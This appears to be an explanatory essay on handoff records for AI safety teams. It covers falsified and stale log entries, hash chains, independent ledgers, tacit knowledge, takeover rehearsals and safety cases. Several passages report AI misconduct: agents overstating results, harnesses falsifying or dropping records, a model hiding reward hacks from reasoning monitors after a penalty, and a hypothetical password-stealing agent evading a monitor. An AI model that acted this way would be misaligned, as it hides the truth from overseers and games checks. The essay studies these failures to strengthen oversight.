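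People misreport too. At Texas City, a supervisor initialled alarm checks that nobody had finished. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners who work with algorithmic systems, and 23 said that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. The paper lists other ways to cheat, including outright falsification, but only as possibilities, and it doesn't count how many respondents had seen them.

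Careful reading is a weak defence. For *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five harnesses run 14 programming tasks, then made one change to each of 115 records. They removed a message, changed one (for example, so that a failed test appeared to have passed), or added one that the model never wrote. Readers saw either the original or the altered copy and had to judge whether someone had altered it:

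| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, mainly by marking everything as suspect. The researchers had refined the changes until a strong model could not find them even with both copies side by side, so cruder falsehoods would be easier to catch. All three models overestimated the share of their evidence that rested on something besides the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Format checks don't help either, since the false record Brandes constructed passed all of them.

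A false entry is easier to expose if it refers to something its writer did not compose. The monitoring team's entry about 30 false alarms should link to the output file and identify the script version, the monitor version and the 200 transcripts, so that a successor can rerun the evaluation. The new count may differ from 30, because the monitor once scored a transcript 62 and later scored the same one 58. The entry should state how much results vary between runs, or a successor could mistake an honest entry for a false one.

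Software should record whatever it can observe, such as the time of a change, the command an agent ran, the test result and the threshold in force. This gives agents fewer opportunities to misdescribe their work. Automatic records can still be wrong. The level gauge at Texas City was inaccurate, and the airline tests mixed the grader's actions into the agents' records. Important automatic readings therefore still need to be checked occasionally against a different source.

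People and agents have to write only what instruments can't record, mainly reasons and interpretations, and they should mark which statements are inferences. For example, a writer could easily use the same confident tone for "24 of the 30 false alarms came from the nightly job" and "Treating the nightly job separately would remove them." A successor can repeat the count, but nobody has tested the prediction.

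### Entries that have become false

An accurate entry can go out of date. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, old entries worked well until the rules reversed. After that, an agent that could see every old entry did worse than one with no memory.

Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when memory does more harm than good. Let ξ be the probability that an outdated entry comes up when the agent looks for a fact, and η the probability that the agent then follows it. Let b be the improvement in the success rate from entries that are still valid. Memory is worse than no memory if

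ξη > b

If outdated entries come up in 60% of tasks and the agent follows them half the time, they spoil 30% of tasks. The rest of the memory then has to raise the success rate by more than 30 percentage points for the memory to help overall.

Letting the newest entry replace the old one did not help in this simulation because the agent stored only successes. It kept repeating the old action and failing, so it never had a new success to store. The method that hid contradicted entries also counted failures, and it retired an entry once it had failed often enough. Most of its remaining errors came in the first few tasks after the reversal. A few failures are acceptable when an agent is learning that a software tool has changed, but the monitoring team's failures would be missed leaks.

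In a separate test with a real language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 300 questions about facts, some of them replaced by later statements. The model got 58% right when its memory kept every statement active and 89% when only current statements stayed active. Even with only current statements active, it got just 4% right on questions that required combining several facts, so removing outdated entries is not enough for those questions.

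**Expiry conditions.** *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) points out that agents' memory systems decide whether an entry is valid when they store it, but don't state when it stops being valid. The writer often knows this and can include it in the entry. For example, the count of 30 false alarms holds until someone changes the monitor's model or the nightly job. If no such event is obvious, the writer can give a date for the next review. The writer should also state that an expired entry needs to be checked again, because a successor could otherwise mistake an expired blocker for permission to proceed.

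An agent's memory can mark old entries as superseded, as teams do with decision records, but the mark may not stop agents from using them. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) gave five memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question. Two systems ranked the revoked policy above the current one in every scenario, and agents that relied on them took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The study recommends checking for revoked entries every time an agent reads from memory and withholding them.

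Automatically retiring old entries when new ones arrive can also remove entries that are still true. In one test in *TASK Memory* (2026), a crude rule for matching new entries to old ones wrongly retired 47% of the entries in a collection on a single subject. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a system that filed a permanent allergy under current health, then replaced it with a passing cold. For important entries, whoever writes the replacement should therefore name the entry it replaces. It also helps to include the old value in the new text, as in "Threshold 55 since March, previously 70". In *Ground Truth First*, a system that worded entries this way correctly answered 79 of 81 questions about earlier values, compared with 72 for one that kept the old versions as separate dated entries.

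A successor rarely has time to verify every entry, so it matters which ones they check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line notes about a business and let them look up the sources of two before making a decision. According to one note, a discount had driven customers away and must not be used again. A later record had withdrawn that prohibition, and any agent that looked up the note's source would see this.

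The agents looked up the relevant source only about 20% of the time when an outdated note contained a prohibition, compared with 67% when the same note contained none. The prohibition apparently made the matter seem settled. In three runs of the experiment, 75% to 77% of decisions followed the outdated note. When the experimenter used one of the two lookups for the relevant source, 145 of 150 decisions matched the current record, compared with 34 of 150 when the agents chose what to look up.

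One sentence of instruction corrected most of this by telling agents to prefer notes that "state a limit on a candidate direction", meaning a limit on an action they were considering. In a related test, the same instruction raised the share of decisions that matched the current record by 89 percentage points. Showing the date of the latest source next to each note made no clear difference. Agents that could look up four of the six sources usually chose the right one without help.

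In this scenario, the agents mistakenly avoided something that had become permissible. That is usually the less harmful mistake in safety work, and a team may not mind if successors treat blockers as binding without checking them. A note about an approval that someone later withdrew would be more dangerous, but Nakayashiki did not test that case. A successor on the monitoring team should check both blockers and approvals before changing the threshold, but does not need to check most other entries.

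### Entries that someone altered later

A *hash chain* makes later changes to a log detectable. It uses a hash function H, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and even a small change gives a different one. Each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ is its hash, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end.

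A toy version makes this concrete. Let each entry be a two-digit number, and let H be the remainder after division by 97. The chain starts with h₀ = 1. The monitoring team logs the old threshold, the new threshold and the number of false alarms:

| Entry | Joined with the previous hash | Hash | After someone changes 55 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threshold 70 | 170 | 73 | 73 |
| 2. Threshold 55 | 7355 | 80 | 7360 gives 85 |
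| 3. False alarms 30 | 8030 | 76 | 8530 gives 91 |

Recalculating the chain after the change gives a final hash of 91 instead of 76. The third hash changes even though nobody edited the third entry, so a single final hash protects the whole log.

The toy function is too weak for real use, because changing 55 to 60 and 30 to 15 would produce 76 again. Real hash functions, such as SHA-256, have so many possible outputs that nobody can find such a match in practice. Git uses the same principle by identifying each commit with a hash that depends on the files and the previous commit.

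The chain protects the log only if somebody else holds a copy of the final hash. A person who controls the whole log can change the second entry, recalculate everything after it and present a consistent chain that ends in 91. Only someone who noted the original final hash, 76, beforehand can detect the change. With hashes noted at regular intervals, an auditor could have caught the employees who changed their data before an audit and changed it back afterwards.

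A valid hash chain doesn't prove that the entries are true or complete. If the team miscounted and wrote 30 instead of 40, the hash of the wrong number is still valid. The chain also shows no gap if an agent raised the threshold overnight and logged nothing. Dai and colleagues tested this by modifying a harness that used a hash chain so that it wrote false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain was valid in all 28 runs.

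### Entries that nobody made

Missing entries are the hardest fault for a successor to notice, and they can occur without any dishonesty. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and asks again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of the 28 runs in one set, it rejected replies without recording them, for this or one other reason. The records still looked complete, and every entry in them was true.

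Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that no amount of care in reading such a log can solve the problem. Their example is a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. Suppose the agent's own log lists two emails, both with approval. Two histories fit this log:

- The agent sent those two emails and no others, so the firm's claim is true.
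- The agent also sent a third email without approval and left it out of the log, so the claim is false.

The log is identical in the case where the claim is true and the case where it is false, so any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both. Either "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of them, so the only reliable answer is that the claim can't be settled from the log alone. Signatures and hash chains don't change this, because they are also identical in both cases.

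A single unapproved email refutes the claim, provided the list of approvals is complete. To confirm the claim, an auditor needs a record that would have revealed any unapproved email, written by someone other than the audited party. In the example, every external email passes through the firm's mail server, which keeps its own log. If that log contains four emails from the agent's account and the agent's log contains only three, the agent's log is missing an email. The auditor still doesn't know whether the agent sent it, because a person may have used the same account.

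The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents any, and that the independent writer is accurate. A mail server helps only if the agent cannot send email another way. Zhao and colleagues invented the case to illustrate the method and have not tested how well auditors do with it.

Dai and colleagues tested a second record, a ledger kept outside the harness at two points the harness could not avoid. One point captured everything that passed between the harness and the model, and the other captured every process the harness started and every file it changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything only in the harness's record had been invented or changed.

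The comparison exposed all 28 falsified records that the hash chain had accepted. In a stricter test, the researchers set the rules before any runs. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no inventions or changes in the 84 unaltered records. A comparison of this kind first revealed SWE-agent's missing replies.

The ledger does not capture the content of a run's last tool output, because the model never receives that output. Whoever operates the ledger could rewrite it, though the model's provider may keep its own copy of the model calls. In this study, the provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and a ledger for months of work might have problems that these runs could not reveal.

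Few teams keep a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept one. Outside investigators therefore depend on what a company gives them. When METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, it noted that its set of transcripts was incomplete. OpenAI then supplied a fuller set, but an ordinary successor may not know enough to ask for missing records.

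The important claim for the monitoring team is that nobody has raised the threshold without sign-off. Zhao and colleagues recommend fixing four things before checking a claim: the rule, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and how to decide. The team could compare the company's server log of changes to the settings file with a list of approvals that the evaluation lead keeps. One increase without an approval would refute the claim. If the server log for a week were lost, the claim would be undecidable for that week, and the team should not report the week as either clean or a violation.

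The sign-off needs the same protection. In another part of the email example, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had clicked to confirm, but the firm's separate approval system had no matching entry. The chat record is weak evidence of the click because the agent's own software wrote it. The evaluation lead should record the sign-off, including the exact new value, in a place that agents can read but not edit.

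### What the safeguards cost

The cheapest safeguard is to add the origin of each statement and a way to check it. The monitoring team's note could look like this:

| Statement | Origin | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is 55. | The monitor writes it next to every score. | Compare it with the settings file. |
| 30 of 200 harmless transcripts raised a false alarm. | Evaluation script, run in May | Run the listed version again. Expect small differences. |
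| 24 of the 30 came from the nightly job. | A person's classification | Read a few of the listed transcripts. |
| Separate treatment would remove these false alarms. | Inference | Nobody has tested it. |
| The evaluation lead has not signed off. | The lead's approval list, 12 June | Look at the list again before acting. |

This takes a few minutes per note. Rerunning an evaluation takes longer, and for a large experiment the successor may be able to rerun only a sample.

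The second record is easy to add in some respects. Dai and colleagues' main mechanism took about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format. The ledger needed to be about as large as the records it checked, though the version they stored was almost three times as large. Setting the rules takes more work. In an earlier test, the program allowed only the exceptions they had named in advance and flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Somebody then had to find the one harmless cause behind most of these false alarms.

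Privacy is a bigger concern, because a complete second record of what the agents did in March would contain the leaked password, and more people might be able to read it. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields needed to settle the claim, and limiting who can read them and for how long. For threshold changes, those fields are the old value, the new value, the time and the account.

People may also resent the extra recording. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 58 of the 100 respondents said record-keeping had changed their organization, and 50 of those 58 considered the change positive. But 23 respondents reported evasion, which is likely when staff find requirements pointless and which makes the records less reliable. This is another reason to let software do the recording where it can.

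Nobody has measured how often each of the four faults occurs in long projects. There is more direct evidence that agents overstate their results and that harnesses drop messages than that agents alter old entries. A team with limited time should therefore start with reproducible results and an independent log of the few actions that could do serious harm. If it keeps its files in Git, it already has a hash chain and only needs to store a copy of the latest commit hash somewhere the agents cannot reach. Routine to-do items don't need these safeguards, because a false one wastes an afternoon at most.

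## Taking over: questions, checks and knowledge that was never written

A successor can have an accurate, up-to-date record and still not understand the work well enough to continue it. Naur argues in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that this is unavoidable in programming, because the main product is the understanding in the programmers' heads, and the code and documents are by-products.

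### The theory of a program

Naur calls this understanding a *theory*, a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory in this sense can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers with the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the activity it supports and why each part is as it is. They can also work out how best to change the program when circumstances change.

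His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written one for a programming language, and group B had to write one for a slightly larger version of that language. Group B started from group A's work, and had the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and access to group A for advice.

When group B proposed ways to add the new features, group A saw at once that several major proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had, even though the documents discussed them at length. The proposals relied on patches that would have ruined a simple and powerful design, and group A suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but so many additions had accumulated that the structure was no longer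 useful.

Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. Newcomers can acquire the theory only by working closely with people who have it, much as people learn a musical instrument. He calls recovering the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible", and advises a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. He reasons that changing a program well requires recognizing how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and that nobody can write down criteria for such resemblances, just as nobody can for how two faces or two tunes resemble each other.

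"Strictly impossible" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Naur adds that such a revival is costly and may produce a theory different from the original, which implies that a new team can arrive at some theory. His cases are also anecdotes from his own experience or that of people he knew. In the compiler case, the documents contained the relevant facts, but group B failed to use them. Pointers in the code to the relevant passages might have helped, but perhaps only someone who already understood the design would have seen why those passages mattered.

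The monitoring team could have the same problem. A successor who has read every record might exempt the nightly job from monitoring, which would remove most of the false alarms without changing the threshold. An agent that stole passwords while running that job would then go unnoticed. Someone who had worked on the monitor since March would probably see the danger immediately, but might never have thought to write it down.

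### Bomb designs and Fogbank

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) similarly argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would to some extent have to reinvent the bomb.

Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a summary for general readers, describes the Soviet Union's attempt to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Even with Stalin's full support, Soviet physicists needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original.

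Missing know-how only partly explains why the Soviet Union took longer than the original project, because it also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Britain also took longer, although several British scientists had worked on the original project, so a few people with direct experience were not enough to match its speed. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

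The United States later had trouble remaking Fogbank, a classified material in some of its warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish a type called the W76. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2009 that NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had left, and little remained of the old production facilities except a small pilot plant. In March 2007 NNSA found problems in its final batches. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the trouble cost $69 million, including $23 million to develop a substitute material.

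NNSA disputed part of this in a list of questions and answers, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It denied losing the recipe and described its difficulties as normal when restarting complex production. But it acknowledged that the departure of experienced staff had made the task harder. NNSA had an obvious interest in denying that it had lost the recipe, but the two accounts agree that the missing people mattered.

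Poor records only partly explain the $69 million cost. NNSA had recognized the risk in 2000 and planned to relearn the process by opening a new plant early enough for two years of trial runs and practising in the pilot plant meanwhile. It also planned to develop a substitute that was easier to make. But the new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA temporarily moved money away from the pilot plant. It also shelved the substitute until 2007, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could again. GAO points out that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead.

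Better records would probably still have shortened the relearning. In the pilot plant, NNSA discovered that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the material. If the staff of the 1980s knew this, a page of notes could have made some of the trials unnecessary. If they used those techniques out of habit, without realizing they mattered, they would not have written them down and might not have mentioned them in conversation either.

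Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) describes a case where good records survived. Workers at the now-closed Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made thousands of plutonium cores for warheads and documented every process in detail. The laboratory says these records now help it make better decisions, though it gives no figures and also values mentoring for lessons that manuals do not contain. Still, the contrast with Fogbank suggests that people could have written down a good part of what they later called lost knowledge.

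### What changes when a model can read everything

An AI model can read far more than a human successor, who has to choose what to read. Los Alamos has built an AI tool called Terrier that searches over two million documents. Most of the people who wrote them have left. The laboratory calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue its eight decades of papers. A model that had read all of group A's documents might well have noticed the facilities that group B overlooked.

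Language models also weaken Naur's argument about resemblance. He assumed that an ability nobody can reduce to written criteria has to pass from person to person. But models learn to recognize resemblances from examples, without written criteria, and software now recognizes faces and tunes this way.

However, a successor that reads everything still won't learn what nobody recorded, such as whether an old convention in the code is still necessary. Some systems are also too large to read at once. Naur's other example, a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories, would fill the largest context window of a current Claude model twice, at ten tokens per line. An agent can search such a system piece by piece, but it has to know what to search for.

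Naur's advice to start afresh becomes more attractive as AI makes programming cheaper, and the strong models in the AWS experiments solved more tasks from a clean start than with a weaker model's edits. But a new program meets only the requirements its builders know about. If the monitoring team rebuilt its monitor without records 14 and 15, it would have to choose a new threshold without knowing about the March leak or the evaluation lead's ruling.

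### What a live handoff adds

Patterson, Roth and colleagues looked for 21 handoff strategies in space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, an American railroad dispatch centre and a Toronto ambulance dispatch centre (*Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, 2004). They reanalysed notes from 422 hours of observation made for other studies, and found 19 of the strategies in at least one setting.

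In all four settings, the outgoing and incoming staff talked face to face and also used documents. Incoming staff usually looked through recent log entries, and shuttle controllers wrote a one-paragraph summary before they left. This left more time to discuss exceptions. Ambulance dispatchers didn't normally list where each ambulance was, because a map showed this. They mentioned where the map was wrong, or things it did not show, such as a broken stretcher.

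Several of the strategies need both people to be present, or at least within reach:

| Strategy | Shuttle control | Nuclear plants | Railroad dispatch | Ambulance dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming person raises topics | Common | Common | Common | If the outgoing person seems to have missed something |
| Incoming person reads information back | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
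| Outgoing person watches the successor work | One-hour overlap | Rare | Rare | Rare |
| Visible sign that responsibility has passed | Answering the audio system | Taking the seat | Taking the seat and answering the audio system | Taking the seat and answering the audio system |

**Questions** let the successor find out what the predecessor forgot or thought too obvious to mention. In 16 shuttle handoffs, incoming staff asked 75 questions. Eight tested for errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" The others opened a topic, asked for detail or confirmed that the listener had understood. A handoff note can anticipate some of these questions, but its writer cannot see which parts confuse the reader.

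**Overlap** exposes misunderstandings that questions do not reveal. Someone may believe they have understood and still reach for the wrong control. During the shared hour in mission control, the outgoing controller could see the mistake and correct it.

**A clear moment of transfer** prevents each person from thinking the other is in charge. One ambulance dispatcher called it "almost insulting" for a colleague to plug in their headphones too early, because doing so signaled that they were taking over. The outgoing person stayed responsible until the update was complete. Shuttle staff once delayed a transfer for several hours because they had not yet diagnosed a fault in a power unit.

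Ohio State University's *Strategies Could Make For Safer Shift Changes At Hospitals* (2004) reports that the researchers were surprised by the absence of read-back. Questions and overlap may have served the same purpose. I-PASS includes read-back, but studies of I-PASS did not test that step separately.

The study by Patterson and colleagues is best read as a description of what experienced people do when a mistake could be serious. They did not test whether any of the strategies prevents mistakes, and they may have missed some strategies because the observers were originally looking for other things.

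### Conversation and record together

In *The importance of the verbal shift handover report*, Randell, Wilson and Woodward (2011) describe 48 shift handoffs on three hospital wards in England. The staff were good at choosing what the next person needed. They went over routine matters quickly and gave reasons when something was unusual.

On one ward, the outgoing nurse reported that a patient was due for a repeat heart scan. The incoming nurse disagreed, because she had read the patient's notes before the handoff. They fetched the record, in which a doctor had written that the repeat scan was unnecessary. The record made the disagreement easier to settle, but the outgoing nurse would have gone home still believing the mistake if the two had not talked.

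In another handoff, a doctor realized while describing the night that she and a nurse had probably been talking about different patients. Explaining work can evidently reveal an error even if the listener contributes nothing, and careful writing might sometimes do the same.

Conversation did not always work this way. On the children's surgical ward, incoming nurses asked few questions. On the general medical ward, the researchers found no evening handoff from the ward doctors to the on-call team, although managers expected one. In the admissions unit, an incoming doctor had to ask for the name of a patient she had just heard about. Randell and colleagues did not measure harm to patients, so their examples show how conversation can catch errors but not how often it does.

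They conclude that technology should support the spoken handoff, not replace it. For example, in an earlier study they cite, colleagues seemed to ask more questions when junior doctors projected their handwritten summary onto a wall, including questions about items that nobody had mentioned aloud.

### A fresh look at the work

A newcomer can also notice problems that the predecessor has stopped seeing. Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues studied this in anaesthesia in 1982, using reports of errors and equipment failures around the time one anaesthetist relieved another. They found more cases where the newcomer discovered a problem than where the change of staff caused one. Such reports depend on what people noticed and remembered, so they cannot show whether relief makes operations safer overall. But they suggest how a handoff could do some good even if it also loses information.

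Patterson says in Ohio State University's account that someone who has worked on a problem for a while may become fixed on one solution, and that a new person can break that fixation.

This benefit conflicts with the main purpose of a record, which is to save the successor from repeating the predecessor's thinking. Shuttle controllers always passed on their team's position on possible changes of plan. One team, for example, thought a power unit with a hydraulic leak should be off during the return to Earth. The next controller could defend this position if someone reopened the question, but was also less likely to doubt it. The strong models that did worse after reading a weaker model's reasoning show that AI successors face the same conflict.

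The conflict is smaller if the successor receives the record in stages. Restrictions and completed actions should come first, because a successor who acts on a fresh opinion about them could do damage before anyone corrects it. The successor may still question a restriction, but only by asking the restriction's owner. Measurements can come next, followed by the predecessor's explanations once the successor has formed a view.

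On the monitoring team, the successor would read the blocker on the threshold first, then look at a sample of the 30 false alarms before learning that the predecessor blamed the nightly job for 24 of them. If both reach the same explanation independently, the team has more reason to believe it. This takes time, so it makes sense only for the few conclusions that much of the later work depends on. Nobody appears to have tested this order of reading.

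### When the predecessor is gone

Many successors cannot ask the predecessor anything, but four substitutes can each provide part of what a conversation would.

The easiest check is to have the successor *restate the task* in writing before changing anything. The restatement should cover what is finished, what remains, what they may not do and what they plan to do first. Someone who knows the work can then correct it, much as a predecessor would after a read-back. If nobody knows the work, a second reader can at least compare the restatement with the record. The successor should quote the blocker exactly but put everything else in their own words, because copying sentences from the note doesn't show that they understood it.

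The successor should also *rerun the checks* that the next decision depends on. This is easier if the note lists a way to check each statement. Incoming staff in all four settings that Patterson and colleagues studied did something similar by looking over the current status themselves.

For other questions, the successor can search the full log or question a model about it. Terrier, for example, answers with results from documents that address the query, which the reader can check. Asking a narrow question, such as "Did anyone test a special alarm for passwords?", also exposes the successor to less of the predecessor's reasoning than reading the whole history would.

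If the predecessor was an AI model that is still available, and the team saved its session history, they can load that history into a new session and ask the model about it. The model may invent a plausible reason for a choice that the history does not explain, so the successor should ask for the passage that supports each answer and treat an answer without one as a guess.

None of these substitutes settles who is responsible. The monitoring team could name the person in charge on one line of its handoff note, and change the name only after someone has accepted the successor's restatement. If an AI agent does the work, the named person should stay in charge between sessions, and the harness could let only one session at a time edit the settings.

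### A takeover rehearsal

The remaining substitute is a *takeover rehearsal*, in which an outsider tries to resume the work from the record alone while the predecessor is still there to correct the record. Suppose the monitoring team's engineer is leaving at the end of June. The team could run a rehearsal two weeks earlier:

1. The engineer and the evaluation lead write down the pass criteria before anyone starts.
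2. The team copies the code, settings, records and test transcripts to a separate system. The outsider must be able to change the threshold there, since a restriction that nobody can break is not being tested.
3. An engineer from another department receives what a real successor would have, with the instruction "Reduce the monitor's false alarms." The instruction does not mention the sign-off.
4. The outsider writes a restatement and then works for a day. The departing engineer watches without helping, and notes every question that the record should have answered.
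5. The team corrects the record and repeats the rehearsal with someone else, because the first outsider now knows too much.

During the day, the team sends the outsider some messages and secretly makes one entry out of date. These are possible pass criteria:

| What the team tests | Task or event | The outsider passes if they |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Report what is finished | explain that nobody has run the 200 harmful transcripts |
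| Reasons | A colleague suggests 60 as a compromise | point out that a repeat run scored the March leak 58 |
| Restriction | A manager asks for a higher threshold today because reviewers are overloaded | leave the threshold and the scoring alone, and contact the evaluation lead |
| Evidence | The note contains one outdated entry | notice the mismatch before relying on the entry |
| Next step | Continue the evaluation | produce results for the 200 harmful transcripts |
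| Understanding | The nightly job will soon replace live passwords as well as test ones | realize that special treatment for the job could now hide a real theft |

If the outsider breaks the restriction, the whole rehearsal should count as a failure, however good the rest of the work is. Failure on any other line shows the team which part of the record to improve. The last line is closest to Naur's concern, because it requires the outsider to respond to a change that no document mentions.

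The team should also give a second outsider only the code and settings. If this person does as well as the first on a line, the record may have added little there.

With AI agents, the team can and should run the rehearsal many times, because one success may be luck. An agent that breaks the rule in 14% of runs still has about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without breaking it (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 20 clean runs cannot rule out a rate that high. With 60 clean runs, the violation rate that would have the same chance of going unnoticed falls to about 5%.

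As far as the published research shows, no one has tested the rehearsal as a whole. The experiments on agent takeovers compared kinds of handoff, but did not test whether a team that rehearses and corrects its record has fewer failures when someone leaves. An outsider who knows the rehearsal is an exercise may also be more careful than a busy successor, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

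If outsiders keep failing the question about live passwords even after the team improves the record, the team has probably found something it does not know how to write down. It should then have the departing engineer work alongside the successor for a few weeks, or at least remain available for questions.

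## What AI laboratories and the law keep

Outsiders cannot practise taking over a laboratory's safety work because laboratories publish few of the records needed to do so. They publish safety policies, test results and accounts of some incidents, but rarely the working notes someone would need to continue the work. The best-known exception is Meta's log of how it trained a language model, which has little to do with safety.

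### The OPT-175B logbook

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, along with its development notes and the full logbook of the training run. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, the company wanted to make it easier for other researchers to build on the work. Meta also disclosed in the notes how much computing and human effort the model took.

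The engineers on call wrote the logbook while they kept the training run going. Its 114 pages cover about two months of training, from November 2021 to January 2022, on roughly 1,000 graphics processors. Machines kept failing, and the engineers had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. When the model's prediction error rose suddenly, they went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with a lower learning rate, which makes the model change more slowly. They also tried different training methods partway through. In an online discussion that nharada started, one reader suspected that such mid-run changes are common but underreported. The same reader noted that the team kept its log in a single document, with each new entry at the top, and used no special software.

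A newcomer could learn from this document what had failed, what the engineers tried and which settings they changed. Its entries run from newest to oldest, so an engineer coming on call would see the latest problem first.

Simple questions about the whole run are harder to answer. *OPT-175B*, a technical note on the model, reports that the start and end dates are 63 calendar days apart, while one engineer gave the training time as 56 days. The log's 114 pages may explain the missing week, but a reader would have to search for it. The note also estimates that the system did useful training only 52% to 59% of the time. A successor who wanted to know whether the run still needed an old workaround would also have to search the log.

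No laboratory appears to have published a comparable log of safety work.

### A penalty on the wrong text

Some mistakes would be hard to find even in a log like Meta's. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally penalised shortcuts in the model's *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Developers read this text for signs of bad behaviour, so they don't want to teach the model to hide things there.

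*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

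If the 26% increase is in the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Anyone who monitored the model only by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have thought it was improving.

These figures show what the penalty did, but not which record would have led a later engineer to the faulty setting, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. A line in the settings such as "penalty for shortcuts: on" would not have been enough, because the penalty was intended but applied to the wrong text. The most useful record would therefore be a saved example of the exact text that the grading software received, with the score it gave. An engineer who opened one example could see that the text included the model's reasoning.

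The example would alarm only an engineer who knew the reasoning should not be there. A decision record could state the rule and the reason for it, but someone would still have to check whether the software follows it. OpenAI had a policy against grading its models' reasoning, but accidentally graded it while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It discovered this through a new automated system.

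OpenAI then investigated whether the accident had made the models' reasoning less reliable and concluded that a large effect was unlikely. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside review published by Redwood Research, estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. A company can do this kind of investigation only if it can still tell which runs the error affected and which released models came from them.

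### Safety cases that have to stay true

Some laboratories now plan to record in one document why they consider a system safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a *safety case* as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe enough. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, and aviation and other industries later adopted it.

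The monitoring team's safety case might claim that a coding agent is unlikely to leak a password without anyone noticing. The argument could have three steps:

1. The monitor gives most leaks a score of 55 or more.
2. A person reads every transcript that raises an alarm.
3. The agents cannot switch the monitor off.

Each step needs its own evidence, and the first has almost none yet because nobody has run the 200 harmful transcripts. If the team later replaces the model behind the monitor, the evidence for the first step will no longer apply, but the evidence for the other two may still hold. A successor who has the whole argument, rather than only a folder of test results, can see which tests to repeat without having to work out what each result was supposed to support.

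Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize existing work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy. In other industries, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until its retirement. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that tests before release are only one part of the argument for its safety. They want AI safety cases to cover earlier choices too, such as how developers trained the model. They also repeat older warnings about "shelf-ware", safety cases that people write once and then ignore, and "paper safety", documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision.

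The paper's criticism fits a successor's needs, since a deployment decision is only one moment in a long project. The paper supports this criticism with practice in other industries and a worked example, but does not measure whether AI developers who maintain a safety case have fewer failures.

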